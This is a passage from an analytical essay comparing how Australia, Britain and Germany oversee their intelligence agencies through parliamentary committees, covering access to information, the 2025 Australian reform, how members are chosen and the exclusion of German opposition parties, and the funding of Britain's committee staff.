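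This ministerial veto is narrower than the British one, which also lets ministers withhold information on the grounds they could use to refuse an ordinary select committee. It is also harder to use quietly, because the minister must send a copy of each certificate to the presiding officers of both houses. But the committee is already barred from requiring sensitive information, which protects so much that a minister may seldom need a certificate.

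The limits on publication are as strict as Britain's. Before presenting a report, the committee must ask the responsible minister whether any of it would or might disclose protected information. If the minister advises that it would, the committee may not present the report. The committee also needs written permission from an agency's head to publish evidence that the agency's staff gave in private. A member who leaks this evidence risks two years in prison.

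The Australian rules suit slow inquiries better in one respect, since a new committee may treat the evidence from a review interrupted by an election as its own. The PJCIS used this rule in 2025, when it took up a bill very similar to one its predecessor had not finished reviewing.

### What the inspector-general checks instead

The inspector-general is an independent official who can investigate an agency after a complaint, at a minister's request or on the office's own initiative. The office mainly examines legality and propriety: whether an agency obeyed the law and its minister's directions, respected human rights and behaved properly. It can compel witnesses to answer questions and produce documents, and its staff can enter agency premises and places where ASIO is questioning someone under a warrant.

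In the ASIS example, the inspector-general could read the internal review, question the officer who made the approach and decide whether anyone had broken the rules. The inspector-general would then report to the responsible minister. Under the law before June 2026, the committee could ask the inspector-general for a briefing but could not insist on receiving operationally sensitive information.

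The best-known argument for this division comes from Michael L'Estrange and Stephen Merchant's official 2017 review of the intelligence agencies, which Taylor quotes. They saw a practical benefit in keeping the expertise to examine operations in one independent office with strong powers. If the committee also investigated operations, the agencies would have to report twice, and the two overseers would both need the same kinds of staff and might investigate the same incident at once.

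Britain's rendition inquiry supports the point about expertise, because it needed extra staff from the government. A permanent inspector can routinely inspect six agencies' operations without waiting for a scandal, which a dozen busy politicians could not do.

The objection about duplication is weaker. Two bodies can look at the same operation for different reasons, and sensible chairs could agree on who goes first. The division also leaves out whether an operation was a good idea, which voters might well want to know. A lawful and proper operation can still waste money, or damage relations with a neighbour for very little gain. The inspector-general's remit is legality and propriety. ONI evaluates the agencies' performance, but the committee may not review those evaluations, so the judgement stays mostly inside the government.

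Browne makes a broader case against the division by comparing Australia with the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing group: Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Browne, the British, Canadian and American committees can review operations, while those of Australia and New Zealand cannot. The Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law, at the University of New South Wales, used a similar comparison in 2020 to support a bill that would have strengthened Australia's committee.

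Browne's comparison is right about the statutes but overstates Britain's powers. Browne writes that in some of these countries an inquiry into a current operation can proceed unless the government limits it. In Britain, such an inquiry cannot start without the Prime Minister. Giving the PJCIS the British power would therefore be a smaller gain than Browne's table suggests, while giving it the German panel's powers would change much more.

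Browne's strongest example is ASIS's alleged bugging of East Timor's government offices in 2004, while Australia and East Timor were negotiating over undersea oil and gas. Australia later prosecuted a former intelligence officer known as Witness K and his lawyer, Bernard Collaery, for revealing secrets about the operation. The PJCIS had no power to ask who had ordered the bugging or whether a commercial negotiation justified it. The inspector-general could look into whether it was lawful and proper, but parliament had no committee that could examine the affair in secret and tell members whether to be worried.

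### One law, three inquiries

The committee has far more influence over bills, provided the government gives it enough time. In 2018 it did not get enough time to review the Assistance and Access Bill, which let police and intelligence agencies ask or order technology companies to help them access encrypted messages. An order could require a company to build a new tool for this purpose, but could not require it to introduce a "systemic weakness" into its products. The bill did not define that phrase, although much of the protection for ordinary users depended on it.

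The government sent the bill to the committee in September. In late November, while members were still taking evidence, ministers pressed them to finish so that the agencies would have the powers before Christmas. The committee reported on 5 December with seventeen recommendations, including one to clarify "systemic weakness". Parliament passed the bill the next day, the last sitting day of the year.

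The government did add a definition, among many other amendments, but neither the committee nor the companies had a chance to test the wording. Labor, then in opposition, complained that the amendments did not do everything the committee had agreed, but voted for the bill anyway, expecting more changes in the new year. The government counted the recommendations as accepted, though Labor did not think it had fully accepted them. Any tally of "accepted" recommendations has this problem, because a government can legislate on the subject of a recommendation without doing what the committee recommended.

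The committee then reviewed the new Act twice, according to Taylor's list of its inquiries, once in the same parliament and once in the next. The Intelligence Services Act set a deadline of 30 September 2020 for the second review. These reviews were useful because members could ask how agencies had used the powers. But the committee had lost much of its bargaining power, because the government already had its law.

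Parliament still relies on later reviews when it legislates on difficult subjects. In January 2026 it passed a law on antisemitism, hate and extremism that gave the PJCIS two more reviews, both due to start soon after the relevant provisions have been in force for two years. In one, the committee must examine offences aimed at religious and other leaders, including whether the term "spiritual leader" works in practice and how the offences affect free speech. Anyone charged in the first two years will face the original wording, because the review will not have started.

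### Has lawmaking crowded out oversight?

Taylor argues that the committee's success in reviewing bills has worked against it. Governments regard it as a "safe pair of hands" and send it anything to do with security. The last bill it reported on before the 2025 election concerned transport security. Both main parties supported the bill, which was based on an independent review, and Taylor considered it only very distantly related to intelligence.

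To measure the problem, Taylor sorted 110 inquiries from three parliaments into three categories, including some that an election cut off.

| Parliament | Intelligence | Counter-terrorism | Other security matters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| 2019–2022 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 37 |
| 2022–2025 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 34 |
| All three | 39 | 45 | 26 | 110 |

Only 35.5% of the inquiries concerned intelligence, and even that figure overstates how much the committee examined the agencies. Taylor's intelligence category also includes bills about the agencies, all three inquiries into the encryption law, and nine annual reports on the committee's own activities. Only ten of the 110 inquiries reviewed the agencies' administration and spending.

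But those ten reviews cover every financial year from 2014–15 to 2023–24, so work on bills did not cause the committee to skip a year. The share of inquiries about intelligence also rose slightly, from 31% in the first of the three parliaments to 38% in the last, so the table does not show lawmaking increasingly displacing oversight.

The totals are also a poor measure of effort. At least 27 of the 45 counter-terrorism inquiries were about whether to list or relist groups as terrorist organisations, and the committee completed some of these with a short statement. A review of six agencies' accounts presumably takes much more work.

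The delays are better evidence for Taylor's claim. The review of 2020–21 spending did not appear until after the 2022 election. The 2023–24 review was one of five inquiries that lapsed at the 2025 election, three of them about intelligence. In March 2024 Peter Khalil, then the chair, told parliament that the committee had about fourteen inquiries under way. A committee with that many deadlines may hold every annual hearing and still have no time to follow up a strange answer. The table does not include these missed follow-ups, which may be the most important loss.

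Taylor proposed sending some bills to a subcommittee or a sister committee to free time for oversight. *Further reforms required for parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies* (2025), a reply on ASPI's own site, The Strategist, agreed that the committee was overstretched but called these proposals insufficient. It cited Khalil's concern that the pressure was reducing the amount and quality of evidence the committee could gather on bills. If so, the workload was damaging the committee's legislative work as well as its oversight.

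The reply also rejected Taylor's reliance on trust between the agencies and the main parties. It argued that agencies are accountable to parliament, so their openness should not depend on who sits on the committee. The principle is sound, but the Act does not entitle the committee to most of the operational context that the agencies share with it, so until parliament changes that, a committee the agencies distrust would know less.

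### The 2025 reform

L'Estrange and Merchant had proposed letting the committee ask the inspector-general to investigate operations, which would give it some influence over them without the power to investigate them itself. They also wanted both the committee and the inspector-general to cover all ten agencies in what Australia now calls its National Intelligence Community. Parliament took more than eight years to pass both proposals into law.

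A bill introduced in December 2020 would have made some of the changes. The committee spent fourteen months reviewing it, and the bill lapsed at the 2022 election without a debate. A broader bill followed in June 2023. The committee held a hearing that December but had not reported when the 2025 election ended the parliament. *Further reforms required* called the eight-year delay "indefensible". Governments were responsible for much of the delay, but the overloaded committee also slowed its own reform.

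The government tried again on 30 July 2025 with the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill. The Greens senator David Shoebridge wanted a different committee to examine it, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament. The Senate rejected his motion, so the PJCIS reviewed the proposed changes to its own powers. This time the committee finished in about three months.

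Both houses had passed the bill by 27 November, with eleven government amendments, as recorded in the Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025). It became law on 4 December 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 4 June 2026.

The committee now oversees ten agencies. These now also include the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission and, for their intelligence work only, the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and AUSTRAC, which tracks suspicious financial transactions. Government regulations define what counts as intelligence work at Home Affairs. The government therefore has a large say in how much of the department the committee can oversee, much as Britain's government does through the memorandum of understanding with its committee.

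The committee may now review proposed changes to counter-terrorism and national-security laws, or laws about to expire, "as the Committee sees fit", without waiting for a referral. But this power does not oblige parliament to wait for the committee's report, so a government could still rush a bill through, as happened in December 2018.

**Requests to the inspector-general.** The Federal Register of Legislation's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (2025) sets out the procedure. If the committee heard about the failed ASIS recruitment, it would work like this:

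1. The committee resolves to ask for an inquiry and sends a copy of the request to the foreign minister. The request must concern the legality and propriety of operational activities and not an individual complaint. It may cover matters that the committee cannot review itself.
2. The inspector-general decides whether to investigate. If the answer is no, the office must tell the committee.
3. If there is an inquiry, the inspector-general uses the office's normal powers and reports to the minister and the Attorney-General.
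4. The inspector-general drafts a separate written response for the committee. The head of ASIS must agree that its terms would not harm security, foreign relations or law enforcement methods, or reveal operationally sensitive information.
5. If they cannot agree, or if the inspector-general decides that any response would be harmful, the committee receives only a notice that it will get no response on those grounds.

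The fourth step gives the head of the agency under investigation a say over what parliament's committee learns about it. The inspector-general would know whether ASIS had broken the law, but the committee might receive only a few general sentences. Taylor wrote of the same scheme in the 2023 bill that the response need not contain any details or findings, though he still thought the scheme was "probably the least worst of options".

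The new power is still useful. When the committee makes a request, the matter goes before the inspector-general and the minister learns that members of both main parties are concerned. An agency head who blocks a response also knows that the committee will notice. But parliament had considered a simpler arrangement in 2015, when Penny Wong, then in opposition, introduced a bill that would have required the inspector-general to give the committee, within three months, a copy of any report sent to a minister or the Prime Minister. The bill failed, and the government in which Wong is foreign minister chose the weaker power to make requests.

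The reform also widened the list of what the committee may not publish. The list now includes anything that has a national-security classification, or that the committee thinks should have one, unless the head of the agency that produced it agrees in writing. Other additions protect fair trials, public safety and confidential commercial information. The government justified the changes by saying that the new agencies handle sensitive material unrelated to national security. That explains the protection for commercial information, but not why agency heads should control the publication of everything classified.

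### What the committee asked for, and what it got

The PJCIS's *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* (2025) made twelve recommendations. One was that parliament pass the bill, and two were that the government consider changes elsewhere. The other nine were for specific changes, and their wording can be compared with the Act.

| Result | Number | Recommendations |
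|---|---|---|
| In the Act | 3 | Notice when the inspector-general declines a request; two changes to the wording of the committee's new functions |
| Partly in the Act | 2 | Briefings on Home Affairs' intelligence work; a set of changes to the committee's procedures |
| Not in the Act | 4 | Security-cleared personal staff for the chair and deputy; a duty on ministers to specify why a report cannot appear; a new quorum; a power to review the committee's own legislation at any time |

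The committee got three of the nine changes in full and two in part, a modest result for a bill that both main parties supported. Oddly, both wording changes narrowed its functions. One removed "and inquire into" from its power to review legislation, and the other removed a proposed duty to "monitor" the newly added agencies' intelligence work. The committee may have wanted to avoid taking on more than it could do.

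The rejected recommendation on ministers' reasons would have placed very little burden on ministers. A minister can stop a report by advising that it might disclose protected information, and the list of protected information has just grown much longer. If the minister had to name the category, the committee would know which passage to rewrite. As of May 2026, the PJCIS page for the inquiry listed no formal government response that might have explained why the recommendation was left out.

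The Strategist's *The SONIC Bill* (2025), published shortly before the vote, called the bill the most significant reform of intelligence oversight since Hope's royal commissions. That is reasonable in terms of the number of agencies covered. However, the Act kept the basic division of labour by repeating the ban on reviewing operations and extending it to the newly covered agencies.

The same Act also protects defence officials from civil and criminal liability for certain computer operations intended to take effect abroad. If such an operation damages a computer in Australia, the officials must tell the defence leadership. The Parliamentary Library pointed out that nobody has to tell the inspector-general, and that the PJCIS does not oversee the armed forces. Parliament has since created a joint committee on defence, but the PJCIS still oversees the three defence intelligence agencies, according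 to the Parliament of Australia's *Defence Amendment (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence) Bill 2025* (2025).

Taylor had hoped that a defence committee would take some of the load off the PJCIS. The reform allows several subcommittees, which may also help, and it removed three out-of-date reviews from the list in section 29. But the committee keeps receiving new bills to review. Submissions to the PJCIS on an overhaul of the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission were due on 5 June 2026, the day after its new powers began. The Act has changed again since then, and the latest version of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Intelligence Services Act 2001* (2001) is dated 27 August 2026.

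## Who chooses the members, and can critics be kept out?

A committee's right to see files is of little use if its members do not want to ask for them. In all three countries, the governing side can usually keep a particular critic off the committee, although the government cannot appoint whomever it likes. A British Prime Minister can decline to nominate the critic, and a German coalition can vote the critic down. In Australia, the two main political camps divide the seats between them.

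### How members get their seats

In Britain the two Houses appoint the ISC's members, but only from the Prime Minister's nominees. The Prime Minister must first consult the Leader of the Opposition but does not need the opposition's agreement, and has no duty to consult smaller parties. Either House can reject a nominee but cannot propose another, so the Prime Minister can exclude a distrusted backbencher by not nominating them.

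In Germany the parliamentary groups nominate their own candidates, and the Chancellor cannot stop a party from nominating its sharpest critic of the government. But each candidate then needs votes from a majority of all Bundestag members, present or not, which is 316 of 630. The governing parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, won 328 seats in February 2025, and the other parties won 302. Even a united opposition would therefore need fourteen votes from the coalition to elect one of its own.

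Under Australia's Intelligence Services Act, the Prime Minister nominates the members from the House of Representatives, and the government's leader in the Senate nominates the senators. Both must consult the leaders of the other "recognised" parties in their chamber, and must take into account that it is desirable for the committee to reflect the parties' strength in parliament. Each chamber then votes on its nominees. The government must have a majority of the seats. In 2023 Parliament enlarged the committee from eleven members to thirteen and loosened the fixed split of five senators and six members of the House.

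| | Britain (ISC) | Germany (Control Panel) | Australia (PJCIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 9 | 9 in this Bundestag, 6 filled | 13 |
| Who nominates | Prime Minister | Each parliamentary group | Prime Minister and the government's Senate leader |
| Who decides | Each House, for its own members | Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | Each chamber, for its own members |
| Who may not sit | Ministers | Ministers and parliamentary state secretaries | Ministers and the two presiding officers |
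| Who picks the chair | The members | The members | The members, but the chair must come from the government side |
| After an election | No committee until Parliament appoints a new one | The old panel carries on until the Bundestag elects a new one | No committee until parliament appoints a new one |

The members' right to choose their chair can give them less power than it seems to. The CDU/CSU group voted on making Marc Henrichmann chair of the Control Panel on 3 June 2025, more than three weeks before the Bundestag elected the panel. In Australia, The Strategist's *Australia is at critical juncture to reform parliamentary intelligence oversight* (2025) expected Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to "appoint" the next chair, although the Act leaves the choice to the members. If one party has a majority on the committee and its members vote as their leaders wish, the leaders effectively choose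 the chair.

### The vote Boris Johnson lost

In July 2020 the members of Britain's ISC did not elect Chris Grayling as chair, although newspapers had reported for months that Boris Johnson wanted him. Grayling was a loyal former cabinet minister. Critics objected that he had no background in intelligence, and recalled that his department had given a ferry contract to a company that owned no ships when he was transport secretary.

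Johnson nominated five Conservatives, three Labour members and one from the Scottish National Party. If all five Conservatives backed Grayling, he would win. One of them was Julian Lewis, who had served on the committee from 2010 to 2015 and then chaired the Commons Defence Committee. When the new committee first met, on 15 July, Lewis stood against Grayling. He won by five votes to four, with his own vote and those of the four opposition members.

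The Conservative Party withdrew the whip from Lewis the same evening, so he no longer sat as a Conservative MP. A government source told reporters that he had worked with Labour and other opposition MPs for his own advantage. Lewis said the next day that he had received a text message on the afternoon of the vote asking him to confirm that he would support the Prime Minister's preferred candidate. He said he considered the request improper, did not answer it, and had never promised anyone his vote. He added that Downing Street had publicly denied having a preferred candidate, and that the 2013 Act had deliberately taken the choice of chair away from the Prime Minister.

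Lewis was plainly right on the law. The government's complaint was really about party loyalty, and withdrawing the whip was a party punishment that the Act does not regulate. He kept the chair because only a vote of the Commons could remove him from the committee. Johnson had a majority of 80 and could have tried to win such a vote, but he would have had to defend removing Lewis in public. Within a week the new committee published the delayed report on Russia. Grayling left the committee in August, and the party restored the whip to Lewis at the end of December.

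Lewis was the second chair in a row to lose the whip. Dominic Grieve had lost it in September 2019, over Brexit, and had gone on chairing the committee until the election. Under Germany's law, both men would have lost their committee seats too, because a member of the Control Panel who leaves his or her parliamentary group automatically loses the seat on the panel. A German group that expels a member can therefore end that person's access to secrets without the Bundestag's approval. The rule keeps the balance between parties stable, but it gives members a reason not to defy their own leaders.

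In 2009 a Commons committee on parliamentary reform, chaired by the Labour MP Tony Wright, recommended that the whole House of Commons elect the ISC's chair. The Commons adopted the committee's similar plan for departmental select committees and has elected their chairs by secret ballot since 2010. However, the 2013 Act left the choice of the ISC's chair to its nine members.

A secret ballot of 650 MPs is much harder for party managers to control than a vote among nine people who know each other. It would also give the chair a mandate that a Prime Minister could not easily dismiss. One drawback, less obvious in 2009, is that some members are peers, among them the present chair, Lord Beamish. The Commons would have to either elect someone from the other House or rule peers out. The reform would also do little about the rest of the committee if the Prime Minister still chose who could be on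 it.

### Two years without a committee

The committee ceases to exist when Parliament is dissolved, and the Act sets no deadline for replacing it. Only the Prime Minister can nominate members, so a new committee cannot form until the Prime Minister does so.

| Election | Parliament dissolved | New committee formed | Time without a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 30 March 2015 | September 2015 | Over 5 months |
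| June 2017 | 3 May 2017 | November 2017 | About 6½ months |
| December 2019 | 6 November 2019 | July 2020 | About 8 months |
| July 2024 | 30 May 2024 | December 2024 | About 6 months |

The four gaps left the agencies without a parliamentary committee to answer to for more than two years in less than a decade. During the gaps, nobody could publish a finished report. They occurred under both Conservative and Labour governments, which suggests that neglect explains them at least as well as a wish to escape scrutiny. The eight months after Johnson's election are the hardest to excuse, because the Russia report was ready and this was widely known in Westminster.

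Germany took four months to elect a new panel after its 2025 election, but the delay did little harm because the old panel stayed in office. Britain could copy that rule, although some of the old members would have lost their seats in Parliament. A legal deadline for nominations would be simpler. In Australia the gap in 2025 was shorter. The election was on 3 May, and The Strategist wrote on 21 July that the new chair was still expected "shortly".

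### Three empty seats in Berlin

The nine nominations for the present German panel followed the size of the parliamentary groups. According to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025), the CDU/CSU put forward three candidates, the SPD and the AfD two each, and the Greens and the Left one each. Electing all nine would have given the governing parties five members and the opposition four.

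On 26 June 2025 the Bundestag elected six of the committee's nine members. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported that the candidates of the AfD and the Left did not get a majority. The AfD had nominated Martin Hess, a former police officer, and Gerold Otten, a former air force officer. The Left had nominated Heidi Reichinnek, one of the leaders of its parliamentary group. The committee was left with five members from the governing parties and one from the opposition, the Green Konstantin von Notz, instead of the planned five and four.

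In October 2025 the Left nominated another candidate, Clara Bünger, a lawyer who works on domestic policy, but she was also defeated. This suggests that the coalition objected to the party, not just to Reichinnek.

On 5 May 2026 the Left again nominated Bünger, and the AfD again nominated Hess and Otten, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2026). None of them got a seat. In September the panel's chair defended leaving both parties out, according to the agency report *Henrichmann verteidigt Ausgrenzungen im Geheimdienst-Gremium* (2026). The panel still had six members when it questioned the heads of the services in public in October.

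The Bundestag used to be less strict. It elected an AfD member, the former prosecutor Roman Reusch, to the panel in 2018, and rejected the party's candidates only after the 2021 election. The Left has had members on several panels, one of whom, André Hahn, chaired the panel in 2015, when the affair over the American search terms broke. This history weakens any claim that a Left member would make the panel unworkable. The AfD's case is less clear, because the BfV has come to view the party much more severely since 2018.

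### The Greens and the 1986 ruling

After von Notz's own party, the Greens, entered the Bundestag in 1983, the CDU/CSU and the FDP kept it out of the small body that approved the intelligence services' secret budgets, a forerunner of today's trust panel. The Greens challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court and lost on 14 January 1986.

The court held that every member of the Bundestag has an equal right to take part in its work, including decisions on the budget. This principle favoured the Greens, but the court also held that parliament has a duty to protect state secrets and may do so by giving a task to a few members. Parliament may then require that the majority trust those members to be discreet, even if this leaves a whole parliamentary group without a seat. The court treated such an exclusion as an exception that needs weighty reasons of secrecy. Judges Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz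 and Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde dissented.

The Greens responded with a poster whose slogan means, roughly, that whatever is secret from the Greens must be pretty sinister (Calisphere, *Das vor den Grunen geheim ist, muss ganz schon unheimlich sein*). Two weeks after the ruling, they also nominated another of their members for the budget body, according to the Bundestag's *Wahlvorschlag für die Wahl der Mitglieder des Gremiums zur Genehmigung der Wirtschaftspläne* (1986). Forty years later, a Green is the only opposition politician the majority trusts with these secrets. The majority's view of who is reliable evidently changes, and the fears of 1986 now look exaggerated.

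The ruling helps the coalition but does not settle the present dispute. It concerned a budget body, whereas the constitution has required the Control Panel since 2009. The court has also become more protective of individual members. In 2012 it struck down most of a scheme that let nine members of the Bundestag take urgent decisions on rescuing the euro, because it excluded the other members without a good enough reason. The court accepted, however, that secrecy could sometimes justify excluding them.

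The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Unsuccessful Organstreit application by the AfD parliamentary group in the German Bundestag* (2024) announced a more recent defeat for the AfD, in which the court rejected the party's complaints about the election and removal of committee chairs. The Bundestag's *AfD-Kandidaten bei Ausschussvorsitzwahlen gescheitert* (2026) reported that the party's candidates for chair failed in three more committees on 4 November 2026. But a party without a committee chair still has members on the committee who read the papers and ask questions, while a party without a seat on the Control Panel has no one there to do either.

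The Federal Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the votes of 2025 and 2026. State courts have decided similar cases, and the AfD has lost them:

- *Bavaria.* The state parliament elected none of the AfD's candidates to its control panel between 2018 and 2023, although the party tried in several ballots. The state's constitutional court, the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, held that this had not violated the group's rights.
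- *Brandenburg.* The constitutional court rejected a comparable complaint on 6 September 2023, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Keine Verletzung in dem Recht auf Chancengleichheit der Fraktionen* (2023).
- *Saxony-Anhalt.* The state parliament cut its panel from five members to four and filled it with one member each from the CDU, the Left, the SPD and the FDP. The court there found that this did not infringe the AfD's rights as an opposition group, according to the news report *State Constitutional Court*.

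The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof wrote in its decision that a majority may not abuse its right to reject candidates, and that the opposition must be adequately represented on the panel. This condition could matter in the Bundestag, where the opposition parties won 48% of the seats but hold one of the six filled seats on the Control Panel. It is hard to call that adequate, although a state court's view does not bind the federal court.

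### Should the AfD and the Left have seats?

The main argument for excluding the AfD is a conflict of interest. The BfV treats the party as a suspected extremist organisation, so AfD members of the panel would oversee an agency that is investigating their own party, and would hear briefings on right-wing extremism. Many politicians in other parties also distrust the AfD's contacts with Russia, and the panel regularly deals with Russian espionage.

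The panel's rules limit the damage that two AfD members could do. Those members could not demand a file without a majority, and the government may withhold an informant's name even from the whole panel. Requiring members to leave the room when the panel discusses their own party would remove much of the remaining conflict of interest, but it would not address the fear of leaks or the risk that foreign services would tell Germany less. The risk with foreign services is the most serious because they can easily keep their information from the panel.

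The AfD's supporters see the conflict of interest on the government's side. A government that uses an intelligence agency to watch an opposition party has an obvious opportunity for abuse, and the watched party has the strongest motive to find it. With the party excluded from the panel, its voters must rely on its rivals to check that the surveillance is fair. They are unlikely to trust those rivals, so a favorable finding from the panel will persuade almost none of the people who doubt that the surveillance is fair.

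The constitutional lawyer Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf has proposed a test that distinguishes between the two excluded parties. In osna.fm's *Constitutional Expert Questions Exclusion of Left MP from Intelligence Oversight Committee*, she called the rejection of Bünger "constitutionally questionable". She argued that the Bundestag should normally elect the groups' nominees, and that the wish to keep up a "firewall" against a party does not justify rejecting them. In her view, the Bundestag may reject a nominee if there are real grounds to doubt the reliability of the group or the candidate, and surveillance of a party by the BfV could be such a ground.

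Her test is better than the present practice because it requires a reason. The coalition could probably give a reason for excluding the AfD, but it would find this much harder for the Left, whose members have sat on the panel before. But if surveillance by the BfV can disqualify a party, the BfV's assessment helps decide who may oversee it. A court would need to check that assessment independently, and such cases can take years.

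CDU politicians disagree on how to treat the AfD. Boris Rhein, the CDU premier of Hesse, opposes blocking the party, according to ntv's *Hessens Ministerpräsident will AfD im Bundestag nicht länger ausgrenzen* (2026). His comments arose from the dispute over committee chairs, and letting the AfD run a meeting on petitions is different from giving it intelligence reports.

In autumn 2026, Saxony-Anhalt's newly elected parliament put two AfD members on the panel that oversees the state's domestic intelligence office, which classifies the party's state branch as definitely extremist. *Vertrauen auf Zeit* (Manns and Schwab, 2026) found little to object to legally in the two members' election, but pointed out that the AfD can now use the same mechanisms with which the previous parliament had tried to keep it off the panel. The CDU politician Roderich Kiesewetter fears that the presence of the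 AfD and another party, the BSW, will endanger cooperation between intelligence services (*Kiesewetter sieht Geheimdienst-Kooperation durch AfD gefährdet*, 2026). It is too early to know whether he is right, but other German services will soon have to decide what they still want to share with Saxony-Anhalt's office.

The federal rule carries the same risk. It lets a majority keep out anyone it distrusts, which protects secrets only as long as the majority itself is trustworthy. If the AfD and its allies ever held 316 seats in the Bundestag, they could fill the panel with their own members and exclude their critics.

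### Australia's two-party committee

Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition have nearly always shared the seats on Australia's committee, though no law reserves the seats for them. The best-known exception is Andrew Wilkie, an independent who joined after the 2010 election, when Julia Gillard's minority government needed his vote. Wilkie, a former intelligence analyst, had resigned in 2003 in protest at the government's case for invading Iraq, so he was the kind of member an agency might fear. He served until the 2013 election without any known leak.

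The case of one member in one parliament is weak evidence, but it is the only direct evidence either side has, and it does not support the claim that an outsider would wreck the committee.

The argument resumed in 2023, when enlarging the committee to thirteen seats made it easier to include a crossbencher (a member from outside the main parties). An article in The Strategist warned that including one could disrupt the committee's bipartisan and confidential culture and politicise a body that relies on an unusual degree of trust. A reply on the same site argued that suitable safeguards could address the concern about secrecy, that members with different backgrounds and opinions would challenge each other's assumptions more, and that both chambers and all sides of parliament should take part.

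The first argument depends heavily on the word "politicise", but a committee on which only the two parties of government sit is already political, because almost everyone on it either supports the present ministers or hopes to replace them. Such members have good reason to take the agencies' needs seriously. They may also be reluctant to attack practices that began under their own side, as with the alleged bugging of East Timor's government under the Coalition, which Labor did not hurry to investigate once in office.

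The stronger argument for the present arrangement is that the agencies brief the committee on operations largely by choice, and could stop if a Greens senator joined it. The German panel has less of this problem because it can demand files whoever its members are. Australia could therefore broaden its committee more easily if it first strengthened the committee's rights to information.

The composition rule does little to help smaller parties and independents win seats. The Prime Minister only has to "have regard to" the balance between recognised parties, and can do that and still choose nobody from the smaller ones. Independents do not even have a party leader whom the government must consult.

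### Secrecy without vetting

None of the three countries requires members to pass security vetting before they take their seats, though Canada does for its equivalent committee. The usual objection is that vetting would give the intelligence services, or officials close to them, a say over who investigates them. An unfavourable report on an awkward politician's finances or friends could keep them off the committee, and they might never learn what was in it.

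The three countries rely on the selection process and on criminal law instead. In Britain, an ISC member can be convicted under the Official Secrets Act without proof that the disclosure did any damage. German members must keep the panel's deliberations secret even after they leave it. An Australian member who leaks private evidence can go to prison, as can others who pass it on.

These threats have limits, because British and German politicians have strong legal protection for what they say in parliamentary debates. A member determined to reveal a secret could do so in the chamber. No member of the ISC has done this, and according to Lewis the committee does not leak. The criminal law may have helped, but a member who leaked would also lose the trust of the agencies and of colleagues, and careful selection favours people who value that trust.

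That record is the best argument for choosing members by consensus. Agencies tell trusted people more than the law requires, and the committee's criticism is taken seriously when its members are known to be moderate. But when members are chosen this way, governments and the main parties tend to overlook the politicians most inclined to doubt what the agencies tell them. A committee without such politicians may be very well informed and still not ask awkward questions.

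Choosing members by consensus does not always produce a compliant committee. Prime Ministers nominated both Grieve and Lewis, who later fought the government in public. They could do so because the Prime Minister had no power to dismiss them. Secure tenure can partly make up for cautious selection, but it does not help a party that never gets a seat.

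## Who controls the committees' staff and money?

Even determined committee members have little time to read files, because most also have constituents to look after, votes to attend and other parliamentary work. Their staff therefore do much of the reading, notice what is missing and draft the questions. In Germany and Australia, parliament employs these staff. In Britain the Cabinet Office employs them, although the ISC oversees two of that department's units, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

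The ISC reviewed or requested 40,000 documents for its rendition inquiry. At five minutes each, one person would need about two years of full-time work just to read them. A government could therefore obstruct an inquiry of this size without withholding any documents, by declining to pay for enough staff to read them.

### A temporary arrangement since 2013

The Cabinet Office has employed the staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) since 1994. At first this caused no obvious conflict, because the committee oversaw only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The 2013 reform added the two Cabinet Office units to its remit. According to the committee's annual report, published in December 2025, the government and the committee agreed that the staff would have to leave the department.

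They first planned to move the staff to Parliament, but talks with Parliament showed that this was not possible. The annual report does not explain why. In the meantime, the government promised safeguards to stop the people the committee oversees from influencing its staff.

The committee says these promises "have been completely ignored in recent years" and that its staff have come under exceptional pressure. In a public letter of May 2025, its chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards, as reported in The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*.

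This is a serious charge, but the annual report gives no examples of the pressure, so outsiders can't tell whether officials tried to steer an inquiry or were only obstructive about recruitment and working conditions. There is still some reason to believe the committee. In March 2024 its members decided unanimously that it needed an independent office. Most of them had been elected as Conservatives, and a Conservative government was in power, so party rivalry does not explain the complaint. The cuts to the committee's budget are also well documented.

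### A smaller office for a larger job

In 2013 the committee and the government agreed on 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2022/23 the budget had fallen to £1.635 million, despite assurances after the pandemic that the government would restore it. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office cut the committee to nine posts and £1.425 million. That was 40% fewer posts than in 2013 and 23% less money, before adjusting for inflation.

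Nine posts was the maximum, and the committee could not fill them all. Its staff fell to the lowest number in more than twenty years, though it has not published the figure. Money was part of the problem, but the jobs were also hard to fill because staff had less freedom than other civil servants over leave and working hours and had to come into the office.

*Lord Mandelson* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records Beamish blaming the previous Conservative government for cutting the committee's budget and interfering with appointments to it. That is only partly fair, because in April 2025, nine months after Labour took office, the committee learned that its budget for the new financial year had fallen again, to £1.363 million. The cut was later reversed, but it suggests that the problem lay partly in letting the Cabinet Office set the budget, whichever party was in power.

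Meanwhile, the organisations the committee oversees grew. It can't publish staff numbers for all of them, but it has given figures for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the National Security Secretariat and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group. Together, these three grew from about 650 staff in 2013 to about 1,580 now. Dividing these totals by the committee's posts gives a rough measure of its workload.

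| | 2013 | 2024/25 | With the 15 extra posts agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
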